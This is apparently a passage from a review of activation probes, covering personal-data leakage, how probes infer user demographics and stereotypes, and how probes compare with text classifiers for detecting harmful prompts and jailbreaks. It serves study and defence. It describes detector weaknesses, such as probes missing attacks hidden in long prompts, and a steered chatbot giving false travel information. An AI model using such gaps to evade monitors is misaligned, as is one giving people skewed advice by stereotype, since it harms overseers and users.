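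On four other tasks, such as detecting unsafe prompts, the speculative probe matched or beat MultiMax in about half of the 16 combinations of task and model. When Zhang and colleagues trained probes on one collection of unsafe prompts and tested them on another, MultiMax fell from 80.5% to 69%, while a speculative probe with two learned vectors stayed at about 79%. They did not run such a test for personal data, although Rakuten's experience suggests it would matter most there.

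### Stopping a model from reciting personal data

The detectors so far find personal data in text the model is reading. A model can also reveal personal data from its training text, for instance by completing "The email address of Karen Arnold is" with the real address. To prevent this by using the activations, researchers have to change them while the model writes. A probe that recognises email addresses does not necessarily show researchers what to change.

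In *PrivacyScalpel*, Frikha, Ar Razi and colleagues (2025) tried this with Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. They fine-tuned both models on the Enron emails, a public collection of real messages from an energy company, then asked for 3,300 people's addresses in four ways each. Before any intervention, Gemma gave the correct address for about 680 of the 13,200 prompts (5.15%).

Frikha and colleagues first trained a probe on every layer to separate texts with email addresses from texts without them, and chose layer 9, where the probe was most accurate. They trained an SAE with 65,536 features on that layer and identified the features that were most active on email addresses. As the model wrote each new token, they either set those features to zero or shifted them away from a direction associated with email addresses. The table shows some of the results for Gemma. Utility is the average accuracy on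 three sets of general questions, and the columns without an SAE show the same operation on the raw activation:

| Intervention | Leaks, with SAE | Utility, with SAE | Leaks, without SAE | Utility, without SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.15% | 58.5% | 5.15% | 58.8% |
| Set 2,000 entries to zero | 0.01% | 58.1% | 0.01% | 55.4% |
| Shift selected entries, using a probe | 0.00% | 58.2% | 0.03% | 58.1% |
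| Shift by the difference in averages | 0.00% | 56.6% | 0.00% | 57.3% |

Frikha and colleagues conclude that using the SAE consistently gives a better balance between privacy and usefulness. The table supports this most clearly for setting entries to zero, but that comparison is uneven. Setting 2,000 entries to zero removes most of a Gemma 2 2B activation, which has 2,304 entries, but 2,000 SAE features are about 3% of the total. The SAE made little difference when the researchers shifted the activation using a probe. When they shifted it using the difference in averages, the model kept slightly more of its usefulness without the SAE.

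The results also do not show why the leaks stopped. The intervention might block the memorised addresses, or it might make the model worse at writing any email address. The general questions would not reveal the second problem, because answering them does not require writing email addresses.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Logprob Without Causal Verification*, examined this kind of explanation by comparing chosen SAE features with random directions. They fine-tuned three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on invented medical notes, each ending with a patient's name, ID number, phone number and email address. They trained SAEs at three layers of each model, which gave 36 combinations of model, layer and kind of data. For each combination, they selected the feature that most reduced the probability of the correct personal data when suppressed.

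If f is the feature's value and d its decoder direction, the intervention on an activation x is

x′ = x − 2 f d

Subtracting f d once would remove the feature's contribution, and subtracting it twice reverses it. The control makes a change of the same size in a random direction r of length 1:

x′ = x − 2 ‖f d‖ r

If the random change works as well as the chosen one, the effect comes from disturbing the model and says nothing about the feature.

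Lee and colleagues also measured whether the correct tokens fell in the model's ranking of possible next tokens. A lower probability does not always prevent a leak. If the probability of the correct token falls from 90% to 60%, its logarithm drops by 0.41, which counts as suppression under the study's threshold of 0.3. But the correct token is still the most likely next token, so the model would usually still output it.

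The intervention appeared to work in 17 of the 36 cases when judged by probability alone. Only one case also showed a sufficient fall in ranking and an effect at least five times that of the random control on both probability and ranking. Three cases passed when the effect had to be only twice the control's. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, random changes had a larger effect than the chosen feature for all four kinds of data. For names in that layer, all 20 directions drawn at random from the same SAE suppressed them more strongly than the chosen one.

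At three of the nine layers, the procedure picked the same feature for names, ID numbers, phone numbers and email addresses, but none of those cases passed the full test.

The successful intervention targeted names in the middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, where the chosen feature had about 2,000 times the effect of the control. This intervention changed accuracy on three general benchmarks by at most one point, while two of the unsuccessful ones lowered it by 12 to 34 points. So some features do affect personal data specifically, but selecting features by the drop in probability rarely finds them.

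The main experiment used the same measure to choose features and to judge them, so Lee and colleagues ran a follow-up with features chosen by how often they were active just before personal data. Across 9,000 runs, they compared removing each feature with making a random change of the same size. For 146 of the 150 features tested where the personal data measurably affected the model's predictions, the effect of removal was indistinguishable from that of the random change.

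Lee and colleagues did not repeat the PrivacyScalpel experiment, so its reduction in leaks from 5.15% to zero still stands for the prompts it used. They did not try to extract data from the models with adversarial prompts, and they changed one feature at a time, while Frikha and colleagues changed up to 2,000. But their study undermines the explanation that such methods work by removing features specific to personal data. PrivacyScalpel did not test that explanation against random changes.

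An operator can also screen the model's replies as it writes them, without changing its activations. Popovič and Färber designed their probes for this purpose, and found that the probes slowed GPT-2 XL by about 1%, compared with 44% for a separate text model. Such a filter would catch a memorised email address even if nobody knew how the model stored it. But it would also catch an address that the user had just asked the model to copy into a letter, so the operator would still need a rule for which addresses to let through.

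## Can hidden activations reveal who the user is?

A filter that removes names and addresses would keep the sentence "I've got my free bus pass", although it suggests that the writer is past retirement age. If a chatbot's model estimates the user's age from such clues, a probe might be able to read the estimate from the model's activations, even if the user never stated an age.

### The dashboard study

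Chen and colleagues tested this idea in 2024 with Llama 2 13B. Their probes covered age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, each divided into two to four categories, such as lower, middle and upper for socioeconomic status.

The researchers found no suitable collection of real conversations labelled with the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 write 13,900 conversations. A typical instruction asked for a conversation between an assistant and a male user, and told the model to make sure the conversation reflected the user's gender. To check the labels, the researchers had GPT-4 guess the attribute from each conversation. Its guesses matched the assigned label in 88% of cases for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status, but it could not judge education reliably. The researchers dropped a non-binary category, partly because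 the generated data confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

After the user's last message, they added an unfinished sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and used the activation at its last token as the probes' input. The added sentence works like the question in a suffix probe. At the best layer, the probes were 98% accurate for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

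Chen and colleagues concluded that Llama 2 has a "user model", an internal representation of the person it is talking to. Their probes were generally more accurate in deeper layers, which suggested to them that the probes were not just picking up the raw text.

The rise in probe accuracy with depth is weaker evidence than it seems. The added sentence always ends with the token "is", which has the same starting vector in every conversation, so a probe at that position could only guess before the first layer. Its accuracy has to rise as attention brings in information from the conversation, even if that information is just a few revealing words the user typed.

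The researchers then built TalkTuner, a chat window with a dashboard that shows the probes' current estimates and the confidence of each. Nineteen people used it to get advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns, the estimates of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Averaged over all turns, the estimates were right more often for men (70%) than for women (59%).

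The 78% accuracy is less impressive given who took part. All 19 participants had a college degree, at least 17 were between 18 and 64, and 11 were women. A dashboard that always displayed "adult, college-educated, female" would have been right at least 82% of the time.

### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Garg developed a scale for judging probe scores like these. The floor is the score that a predictor can reach from some simple description of the input, such as its word counts. The ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the headroom, and the normalised score is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers:

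headroom = ceiling − floor

normalised score = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A normalised score of 0 means the probe only matches the simple description, a negative score means it does worse, and a score of 1 means it recovers everything the input could reveal.

For numerical targets, Garg measures all three quantities with R², the share of the target's variation that a prediction explains. If T is the target, O the simple description and I the full input, then

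floor = 1 − E[Var(T | O)] / Var(T)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(T | I)] / Var(T)

Here Var(T | O) is the variance that remains in the target T once O is known, and E averages it over all inputs. For categories such as gender, Garg uses accuracy instead of R².

For example, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes to predict a place's coordinates from a model's activations at its name. With Llama 2 70B, R² was 0.91 for places around the world. But spelling alone says a lot about location, and a predictor that used only short letter sequences from the names reached 0.61. Garg had no way to estimate the ceiling here, so he set it to 1, the highest possible value:

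(0.91 − 0.61) / (1 − 0.61) = 0.77

The probe therefore recovered about 77% of what spelling left unexplained, which is good evidence that the model contributes geographical knowledge. For places within New York City, the probe's R² was 0.36 against a floor of 0.33, a gap too small to show that the model has a map of the city.

Garg then computed floors for the user probes from the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released. The simple description consisted of weighted counts of words, word pairs and sequences of two to four characters. The last column of the table covers a second set of probes from the original study, which read the end of the user's message without an added sentence:

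| Attribute | Most common category | Wording alone (floor) | Probe after added sentence | Probe at end of message |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

All four probes that used the added sentence were within the floor's margin of error, and all four that did not were below the floor. Normalised scores are not very useful here because there is so little room above the floor. On gender, being two percentage points above the floor gives a score of about 0.25, while being one point below it on education gives a negative score.

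The baseline is high because the models that wrote the conversations were instructed to make each attribute show. The user's messages alone were enough for 91% to 98% accuracy. Some of the clues were specific to the model that wrote the conversation. When Garg trained the wording classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama 2's, accuracy fell to 88% for age, 76% for gender and 90% for socioeconomic status.

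The published accuracies therefore cannot establish that Llama 2 has a user model, though Garg makes clear that they don't show it lacks one either. When the wording of a conversation reveals the user's attributes, probes could be equally accurate whether or not the model represents its user in detail. Text baselines for harmful prompts are sometimes much lower, which leaves room for a probe to outperform them. A comparable test for user attributes would need conversations whose wording does not reveal those attributes.

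Headroom can also disappear because the ceiling falls. Garg showed this with small transformers trained to combine the results of several studies into one estimate. A new kind of data contained less information about one internal quantity, which lowered the ceiling from 0.82 to 0.47. A probe's R² for that quantity fell from 0.64 to 0.40, but the probe recovered about the same share of the headroom, 82% compared with 78% before. The lower R² was therefore not evidence that the model's representation had become worse. A low score for user attributes may likewise mean only that the conversations contain few clues.

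### Probes on real conversations

Early probes on text by real people gave mixed results. In *SocioProbe*, Lauscher, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) trained small neural networks on the activations of older language models to predict the gender or age of people who had written reviews and social media posts. With RoBERTa large, the F1 for gender was 81% on Facebook posts by public figures but 57% on posts by members of Congress. The researchers suggest that formal writing reveals less about its author. Their probes improved as the language models were trained on more text, with no sign of levelling off.

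*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues, 2026) used two collections of conversations between people and chatbots. PRISM has 8,011 conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, and the Community Alignment Dataset has 26,521 English conversations with 1,220 people in India and the United States. The participants reported their own age, gender, education and other details, but nobody asked them to reveal these in their conversations.

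The researchers trained linear probes on every layer of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, using the activations at the last token of each conversation. They kept each participant's conversations together when splitting the data, so that no one in the test data also appeared in the training data. They measured macro F1, which gives every category equal weight, so poor performance on rare groups lowers the score as much as poor performance on common ones.

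In some of the later layers, the probes generally did better than both random guessing and always choosing the most common group. The best macro F1 was only about 40 out of 100 when the probes had to choose among all the groups. With two groups of equal size, where guessing gives about 50, the best was about 70. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to detect. The comparison did not include a classifier based on wording, so wording alone could explain why the probes did better than guessing.

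Asking a model directly did not work well either. The researchers gave the PRISM conversations to Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, and asked it to identify seven attributes of each user. It did better than always guessing the most common group only for gender (an F1 of 59 against 50) and English proficiency (70 against 59). For education, it scored 33 against 60. It guessed majority groups, such as men, native speakers and people aged 18 to 34, too often.

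The gap between these results and the 94% to 98% on synthetic conversations shows how much the earlier probes depended on obvious clues. But the study did not estimate the highest accuracy possible on these conversations. Someone who asks a chatbot about the weather may give no hint of their religion or marital status, and then neither a person nor a probe could infer these attributes. Researchers could distinguish weak probes from uninformative conversations by asking people to guess the same attributes from the same text.

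### When the topic stands in for the person

Earlier research had found that chatbots give different advice to different groups even when users do not mention their background. If models can barely tell the groups apart, something else must cause much of the difference in advice. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues looked for the cause by ending each conversation with questions such as what salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor. They used 50 questions in each of five areas and compared the answers of three models.

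The differences between groups were often statistically significant but small. Where the recommended salary differed significantly, the gap between the two most distinct groups averaged $360 and never exceeded $571. Individual conversations could change the recommendation by up to $20,000.

The topic of the conversation mattered more than the user's group. The table gives the average difference between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two users in PRISM:

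| | Same topic | Different topics |
|---|---|---|
| Same group | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| Different groups | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Changing the topic added $173 to $184 to the difference, while changing the group added only $3 to $14. Most of the variation remained even when both the topic and the group were the same, so the details of a conversation also matter.

Some effects of topic are easy to understand. Conversations about luxury travel led to higher salary recommendations, and conversations about tight budgets or job searches led to lower ones. Other effects are puzzling. For example, people who had discussed pets were more likely to be told to see a doctor.

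A model can give different groups different answers because their members choose to talk about different topics. In PRISM, younger users discussed job searches more often, and these conversations led to lower salary recommendations. Young people could therefore receive slightly lower recommendations without the model estimating anyone's age. Topic acts here as a proxy for demographics, much as it can be mistaken for style in authorship tests.

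However, topic accounts for only part of the group differences. When Neplenbroek and colleagues added topic to a statistical model of the answers, the influence of demographic features fell by a median of 14%. PRISM's 22 topic clusters are coarse and cover about 70% of the conversations, so finer labels might explain more. In the other collection, most participants started from a preset prompt, which limits how much topic could reflect who they were.

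### Miso soup and mistaken identity

The topic of a conversation can also change what a probe predicts about the user. In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025) simulated 14,000 conversations with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, in which a scripted user asked for advice about foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some of the items were neutral, such as bread, and others were stereotypically linked to a group, such as miso soup to Asian people.

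The probes were trained only on the user's opening message, which either stated an attribute ("I am a 16-year-old") or gave no information. They were then applied later in the conversation, using the same kind of added sentence as in the dashboard study. The probes were 100% accurate on the opening messages, but a list of words would be too, so this test could not show that the probes were better. The more informative test was whether the probes responded to stereotypes when the user had not stated the attribute.

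After six rounds of stereotypically Asian topics, the probe on Gemma classified the user as Asian in 98.8% of conversations, compared with 7.4% when the topics were neutral. For Llama, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. Yet when the scripted user asked "What is my race?", the models almost never named the stereotyped group. When the user asked for a story about a festival from "my culture", however, Llama responded in line with the stereotype and wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

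Stereotypes sometimes outweighed what users had said about themselves. When users introduced themselves as white and then discussed topics associated with another group, the probe on Gemma usually assigned them to that group. It usually misclassified non-binary users in the same way. Most stereotypes affected Llama less, but its probes still assigned the wrong gender in up to 39% of conversations.

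A high reading for "Asian" could mean that the model represents the user as Asian, or only that the conversation is about Asian food. The conversation included the chatbot's replies, which may have contained the word "Asian", and a word classifier could have detected that too. Gemma's probes were also unreliable in neutral conversations, where the age probe tended to predict "child".

The researchers therefore used a second measure that needs no trained probe. They compared the probabilities that the model gave to words such as "Asian" and "white" as the next word of the added sentence. For many of the groups tested, these probabilities also shifted towards the stereotyped group. This measure is more closely tied to the user because the sentence is explicitly about them. But the sentence also prompts the model to guess, which it might not do in an ordinary conversation.

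### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Chen and colleagues tested whether information about the user affects Llama 2's answers by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the activations at ten layers while the model wrote its reply:

x′ = x + N v

where v is the direction given by the probe and N sets the strength. For each attribute, they wrote 30 questions whose answers might depend on it, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, steering one towards "female" and the other towards "male", for example. GPT-4 then had to say which was which.

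GPT-4 matched the answers correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions with the probes trained at the end of the user's message, and for 80% to 93% with the probes trained on the added sentence. Random changes to the activations would have left GPT-4 guessing, at about 50%, so both sets of directions are connected to the attributes. The probes trained at the end of the user's message were less accurate at reading an attribute but better at changing it, which is another sign that a probe's accuracy does not measure how much its direction influences the model.

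The effects could be harmful. When a user asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers steered it towards treating the user as having low socioeconomic status, it claimed there were no direct flights.

This is stronger evidence for a user model than the probe accuracies, but it doesn't show how strong the directions are without steering. The dashboard study suggests that the attributes matter then too. When one man had not mentioned his gender, the dashboard labeled him female and the chatbot recommended dresses. Chen and colleagues noticed several cases like this, where the estimate was wrong about the user but matched the chatbot's answer. Still, the probe and the chatbot could both have been responding to the same words in the request.

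A more detailed approach traces an answer back to individual neurons, the numbers that an MLP layer computes internally before it adds its result to the residual stream. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, score each neuron by its estimated contribution to the output:

contribution = activation × change in output per unit of activation

Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 3 whenever the user is elderly. If the output changes by 0.5 for each unit of the first neuron's activation and not at all for the second's, their contributions to the output are 1.5 and 0. A probe could read the user's age equally well from either neuron, but only the first affects the output.

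Arora and colleagues use labelled examples to compute an AUROC for each neuron from these contributions instead of its activations. A neuron therefore gets a high AUROC for a label only if it affects the output differently when that label applies. They then test selected neurons by multiplying their activations by a chosen factor and observing the new answer.

They demonstrated the method on Llama 3.1 8B with questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. They picked out 23 neurons with meaningful descriptions from the 257 that contributed to the answer, and sorted them into six groups. Suppressing the group for Texas made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing a single neuron associated with capitals made the model answer with the state instead of its capital in most of the 50 questions.

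Arora and colleagues also applied the method to user modelling, which earlier work of this kind had not studied. Tracing could help separate a user's attributes from the topic of conversation. For example, a neuron for luxury travel might raise a salary recommendation without representing the user's income. Researchers could test a supposed income neuron by suppressing it in conversations where richer and poorer users discuss the same topic. If the neuron represents income, the gap between the answers the two groups receive should shrink.

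### A dashboard for the user or a profile for the company

A company could also use TalkTuner's probes without ever showing users the estimates. Users would have no way to notice, because the added sentence does not appear in the chat and reading an activation does not change the reply. Seven of the 19 participants in the dashboard study worried about their privacy, and three of them mentioned targeted advertising. As explained earlier, estimating a known user's income with these probes appears to count as profiling under the GDPR.

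Advertisers can profit from estimates that would be too inaccurate for decisions about individuals. If two groups are the same size, a probe that is right 70% of the time would let a company send an advertisement to an audience in which 70% of people belong to the intended group, instead of 50%. But the probe would be wrong about three in ten users, which would be unacceptable if its estimates determined the advice or prices they received.

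A company may also have many conversations from each user. If a probe is right 70% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 11 conversations would be right about 92% of the time. The real gain would be smaller, because people return to the same subjects and the errors would be correlated. The weak results on single conversations therefore do not rule out accurate profiles of regular users.

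Any company that stores users' text can profile them without access to activations, by training a text classifier or prompting a language model. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues cite a study by Staab and others in which language models inferred personal attributes from social media posts almost as well as people did. A rule that covered only probes would still allow these methods.

Seeing and changing the estimates helped participants in the dashboard study discover biases they would otherwise have missed. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, then lowered the estimate of his socioeconomic status, and the chatbot shortened the trip to eight days. Three noticed that answers became more detailed when they set their gender to male. Five were uncomfortable that the chatbot was making such inferences, but one said of the estimates, "I'd rather see it and be able to adjust it".

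A dashboard can also mislead, because the information a probe detects may not be what caused the answer. A woman who receives a low salary recommendation might blame the "female" label on the screen when the actual cause was an earlier question about job searches. Correcting the label would then do little to change the advice.

Users also have only partial control over these estimates. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández argue that users should know when a model infers their identity and should be able to decide whether it affects the answers. When a user had stated their group, steering the model towards it largely corrected the effect of stereotypes. But when a user had not stated a group, steering towards "no information" generally failed to stop the models from guessing, and they mentioned the stereotyped group even more often in their answers to indirect questions.

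## Are internal detectors as accurate as text classifiers, and what do they cost?

A text classifier doesn't need access to activations, so an operator needs a reason to prefer a probe. The usual reason is that a probe costs less to run, but it is less clear how much accuracy the operator loses.

### What a fair comparison needs

A comparison should train both detectors on the same examples, but Goodfire tested its trained probe against an LLM judge that had only instructions.

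To compare detectors fairly, we also need to set their thresholds so that they have the same false positive rate. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) includes two text classifiers fine-tuned from the same small model, DeBERTa. One would seem nearly perfect on recall alone, since it detected 99.8% of the malicious prompts, but it also flagged 82.4% of the harmless ones. The other flagged only 4.2% of the harmless prompts but caught none of the plainly harmful requests.

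Test data should differ from the training data, because almost any detector does well on familiar text. Mishra and colleagues found that on new prompts from the same sources as the training set, probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998, and even a word-frequency classifier reached 0.96 to 0.98. The detectors' performance differed clearly only on prompts that the researchers had reworded.

Finally, the comparison has to include the cost of labels, training and extra hardware, as well as any delay that the user notices. Activations are free only if the operator already runs the model that produces them.

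The reworded prompts of Mishra and colleagues meet the first three conditions for most of the detectors tested. Each detector learned from 2,000 harmful and 2,000 harmless examples, and its threshold allowed as many false alarms as the chat model's own refusals produced (typically 4.5% of harmless prompts). The probes read the end of the user's request. The figures are medians over 15 chat models:

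| Detector | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|
| Word-frequency classifier | 23.9% |
| Linear probe | 31.5% |
| The chat model's own refusals | 32.1% |
| Linear classifier on sentence embeddings | 32.7% |
| Small neural network on sentence embeddings | 34.9% |
| Small neural network on activations | 36.0% |
| Llama Guard 3, without further training | 39.5% |

With equal training, using activations instead of sentence embeddings improved the small neural network by about one percentage point and did not improve the linear classifier. Llama Guard 3 did best, but its training data was different and far more extensive. The probes had a clear advantage only on harmful requests presented as part of a persuasive argument, where the linear probe's AUROC was 0.11 higher than the linear embedding classifier's. With only 500 examples of each kind, the best activation detector scored 0.77, below the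 embedding classifier's 0.80.

Which detector is more accurate can also depend on the kind of harm. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, a probe caught 59.5% of jailbreaks with a 3.7% false positive rate, while Llama Guard caught 28.9% with a 3.0% false positive rate. On plainly harmful requests, which Llama Guard was built to detect, it caught 97.4% and the probe caught 64.7%. An average over both kinds would mostly reflect how many of each were in the test set.

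### How large a text classifier can a probe match?

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic compared probes with text classifiers of several sizes, all trained on the same 70,000 synthetic prompts. The text classifiers were smaller models from the same family as the main model, and running them would take about 0.6%, 2%, 9% or 25% as much compute as running the main model.

The test set contained about 6,500 harmful prompts. Around 4,000 were dangerous biology questions disguised in various ways, some of them absent from the training data. The other 2,500 came from people who had tried to defeat an earlier safeguard. Many of the harmless prompts were borderline cases that sound dangerous, so the detectors would raise fewer false alarms on ordinary traffic than on this test set. The researchers scored each detector with log-space AUROC, which gives more weight to low false positive rates.

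They also tested an approach between a probe and a separate classifier. They copied the main model's final layer and retrained the copy to judge prompts, leaving the earlier layers unchanged. The copy and the original final layer use the same output from the earlier layers, so judging a prompt requires running only one extra layer.

| Detector | Extra cost, as a share of the main model | Text classifiers with similar accuracy |
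|---|---|---|
| Mean-pooled probe | 0.1% | None (worse than the 0.6% classifier) |
| Moving-average probe | 0.1% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Suffix probe | 3% | Between the 2% and 9% classifiers |
| Retrained final layer | 4.25% | The 25% classifier |

Anthropic keeps the design of its models secret, so the compute figures for the moving-average probe, the mean-pooled probe and the retrained layer are only illustrative. The 0.1% figure is probably far too high for a linear probe. According to the study's summary, the probes perform as well as the 2% classifier, which is at the cautious end of the range.

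The moving-average probe clearly performs well for the little computation it uses. It beats two of the text classifiers, while the other probe at 0.1%, which differs only in how it pools the scores of separate tokens, is worse than all of them. The suffix probe is harder to justify because it takes more computation than the 2% classifier and only narrowly outperforms it.

The retrained layer is the strongest evidence that the main model's activations contain useful information. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement. On prompts like those in training, the single retrained layer made larger errors than full classifiers that did no better in the test. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues conclude that a detector built on a larger model works better on unfamiliar prompts. A developer who compared detectors only on familiar data would have missed this advantage and might have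 chosen a worse detector.

The small text classifiers may also have been weaker than they could have been. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues note that a company planning to run a small classifier on heavy traffic would train it on much more data, or train it to imitate a larger one.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* compared probes on Llama 3.3 70B with fine-tuned classifiers and LLM judges. The test data came from six external datasets, including medical notes and conversations about mental health, and differed considerably from the synthetic training data. To get a score from each judge, the researchers gave it two possible verdicts and compared the probabilities it assigned to them. They could then set a threshold on the scores to compare judges and probes at the same false positive rate, which a plain yes or no does not allow.

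The best probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91. They outperformed the models with 1 billion parameters, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, and the prompted versions of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. The fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and the two largest judges, with 27 and 70 billion parameters, did better than the probes. The researchers estimate that a probe takes about a million times less computation than the largest text classifiers.

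At a 1% false positive rate, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best judge caught 55%. The prompted Llama 3.1 8B did better than the probes at this rate, although they had beaten it on AUROC. If one conversation in 1,000 were high-stakes, only about 4% of the probe's alarms and 5% of the best judge's would be correct. The researchers therefore do not recommend either kind of detector where a false alarm directly affects the user.

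Adding 32 labelled conversations from the target collections to the probe's training data raised its AUROC noticeably, and with more of them it outperformed the prompted 70-billion-parameter judge. The researchers did not give the fine-tuned text classifiers the same extra examples, so those classifiers might have improved as much.

Tillman and Mossing had found that probes could beat prompting without this extra step. The high-stakes study attributes the difference to Tillman and Mossing's training data, which resembled their test data more closely, and to its own more careful search for a good prompt, since probes look better when compared with a poorly prompted judge.

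### Attacks the detector was not trained on

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran the most demanding of these comparisons. Their probes use the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers compared these probes with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro and the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, giving all three models the same instructions for classifying requests. They also tried eight other sets of instructions, but none reduced both false positives and false negatives.

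The nine test sets fall into three groups:

- **Ordinary traffic:** short coding prompts, and long prompts that surround a coding question with whole code repositories. The long ones average more than 900,000 tokens.
- **Hard negatives:** harmless questions about security, both single questions and longer conversations that drift towards the subject without becoming malicious.
- **Attacks:** short requests, requests inside very long prompts, conversations that turn malicious over several turns, requests combined with published jailbreaks, and prompts that Gemini had rewritten to get past safeguards.

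Every test set differs in some way from the data used for training and for choosing thresholds. The training set contained no long prompts at all and only 41 conversations that turned malicious. The table shows the error rates, which are false alarms for the first four rows and missed attacks for the next five:

| Test set | Flash | Pro | Flash Lite | Selected probe | Plain attention probe | Mean-pooled linear probe |
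|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, short | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 1.1% |
| Ordinary, long | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.5% |
| Hard negatives, short | 14% | 7% | 26% | 7% | 10% | 11% |
| Hard negatives, conversations | 20% | 13% | 15% | 11% | 3% | 8% |
| Attacks, short | 9% | 16% | 11% | 9% | 10% | 14% |
| Attacks, long | 6% | 13% | 55% | 3% | 88% | 99% |
| Attacks, conversations | 14% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 36% | 63% |
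| Attacks, published jailbreaks | 9% | 11% | 11% | 2% | 2% | 70% |
| Attacks, rewritten by Gemini | 21% | 34% | 42% | 42% | 43% | 48% |
| **Weighted error** | **2.04%** | **2.21%** | **3.71%** | **2.64%** | **3.53%** | **6.18%** |

The last row combines the nine error rates using the weights described earlier. The published totals match if the weights apply to the average of each group. For Flash, those averages are 0.5% for ordinary traffic, 16.9% for hard negatives and 11.5% for attacks:

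(50 × 0.5% + 2 × 16.9% + 5 × 11.5%) / 57 = 2.04%

The selected probe, which combines attention with a sliding window, comes close to the two stronger Gemini models, Flash and Pro, and beats Flash Lite. It costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model judge. The researchers write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models, but in their table that probe has an error of 2.50%, which is higher than Flash's and Pro's.

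The selected probe catches more of the long-prompt attacks and published jailbreaks than Flash, and it raises fewer false alarms on harmless security questions. But it raises about twice as many false alarms on ordinary traffic and misses twice as many of the rewritten attacks.

The probes differ most on long prompts. The mean-pooled linear probe missed 99% of attacks in them and the plain attention probe missed 88%, although both did reasonably well on short attacks. A plain attention probe can handle long prompts if it is trained on them, and one trained this way had a weighted error of 2.38%. But its training cost 22 times as much because the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory. The selected probe got most of that improvement from its pooling rule alone.

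The researchers also used AlphaEvolve to search for new probe designs. AlphaEvolve is a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite a program and keeps the best versions. It tried about 2,500 designs, and the final one had an error of 2.53%, which is not distinguishable from the selected probe's 2.64%. When the researchers simulated repeating the whole training and selection process, each of the two designs did better about half the time.

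Some of the individual percentages are rough too. All the error rates for harmless security conversations are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that this test set had only 61 conversations. If so, each misclassified conversation would add 1.6 percentage points to the error rate.

### How the error weights affect the ranking

In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues also published results with their original weighting, which gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. This changes the ranking, with the selected probe at 0.88% error and a version with 20 attention heads at 0.87%, both lower than Pro's 0.94% and Flash's 1.32%.

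One reason is that a probe's threshold can be reset to suit the weight given to each kind of error, while a judge's yes-or-no answers stay the same. With less weight on missed attacks, the selected probe's false alarm rate on short ordinary prompts fell from 0.7% to 0.2%, while the share of rewritten attacks it missed rose from 42% to 70%. A judge that gave a score, as in the high-stakes study, could have been adjusted in the same way.

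A single weighted number can also hide a serious failure. With the original weights, the plain attention probe tied with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.94%, even though the probe missed 92% of the attacks in long prompts, compared with 13% for Pro. The probe made up for this by raising almost no false alarms. An attacker who discovered the weakness would only need to make every request long, so the average over the test sets would be a poor measure of the probe's protection.

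### Combining a probe with a text classifier

An operator does not have to choose between the two. In a cascade, a cheap detector screens every prompt and passes only some of them to an expensive one. The average cost per prompt is

total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

where f is the share of prompts passed on. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues count only harmless prompts in f, because harmful ones are too rare in real traffic to affect the cost. Suppose a probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model, the second stage is as large as the main model itself, and the probe passes on 5% of prompts:

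0.1% + 0.05 × 100% = 5.1%

The second stage uses nearly all of that compute, so making the probe more accurate would save more than reducing the probe's own compute. A probe that used a tenth of the compute would save 0.09 percentage points, while a more accurate probe that sent 2.5% of prompts to the second stage would save 2.5 points.

The simplest cascade treats everything the probe does not pass on as harmless. Suppose the probe passes on 95% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, and the second stage correctly flags 90% of the harmful prompts it receives and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. If the two make mistakes independently, then

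recall = 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%

false positive rate = 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.1%

On its own, the second stage would have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%. Compared with that, the cascade misses a few more harmful prompts but avoids 19 out of 20 false alarms. In practice the gain is smaller, because the second stage is more likely to flag a harmless prompt if the probe has also flagged it.

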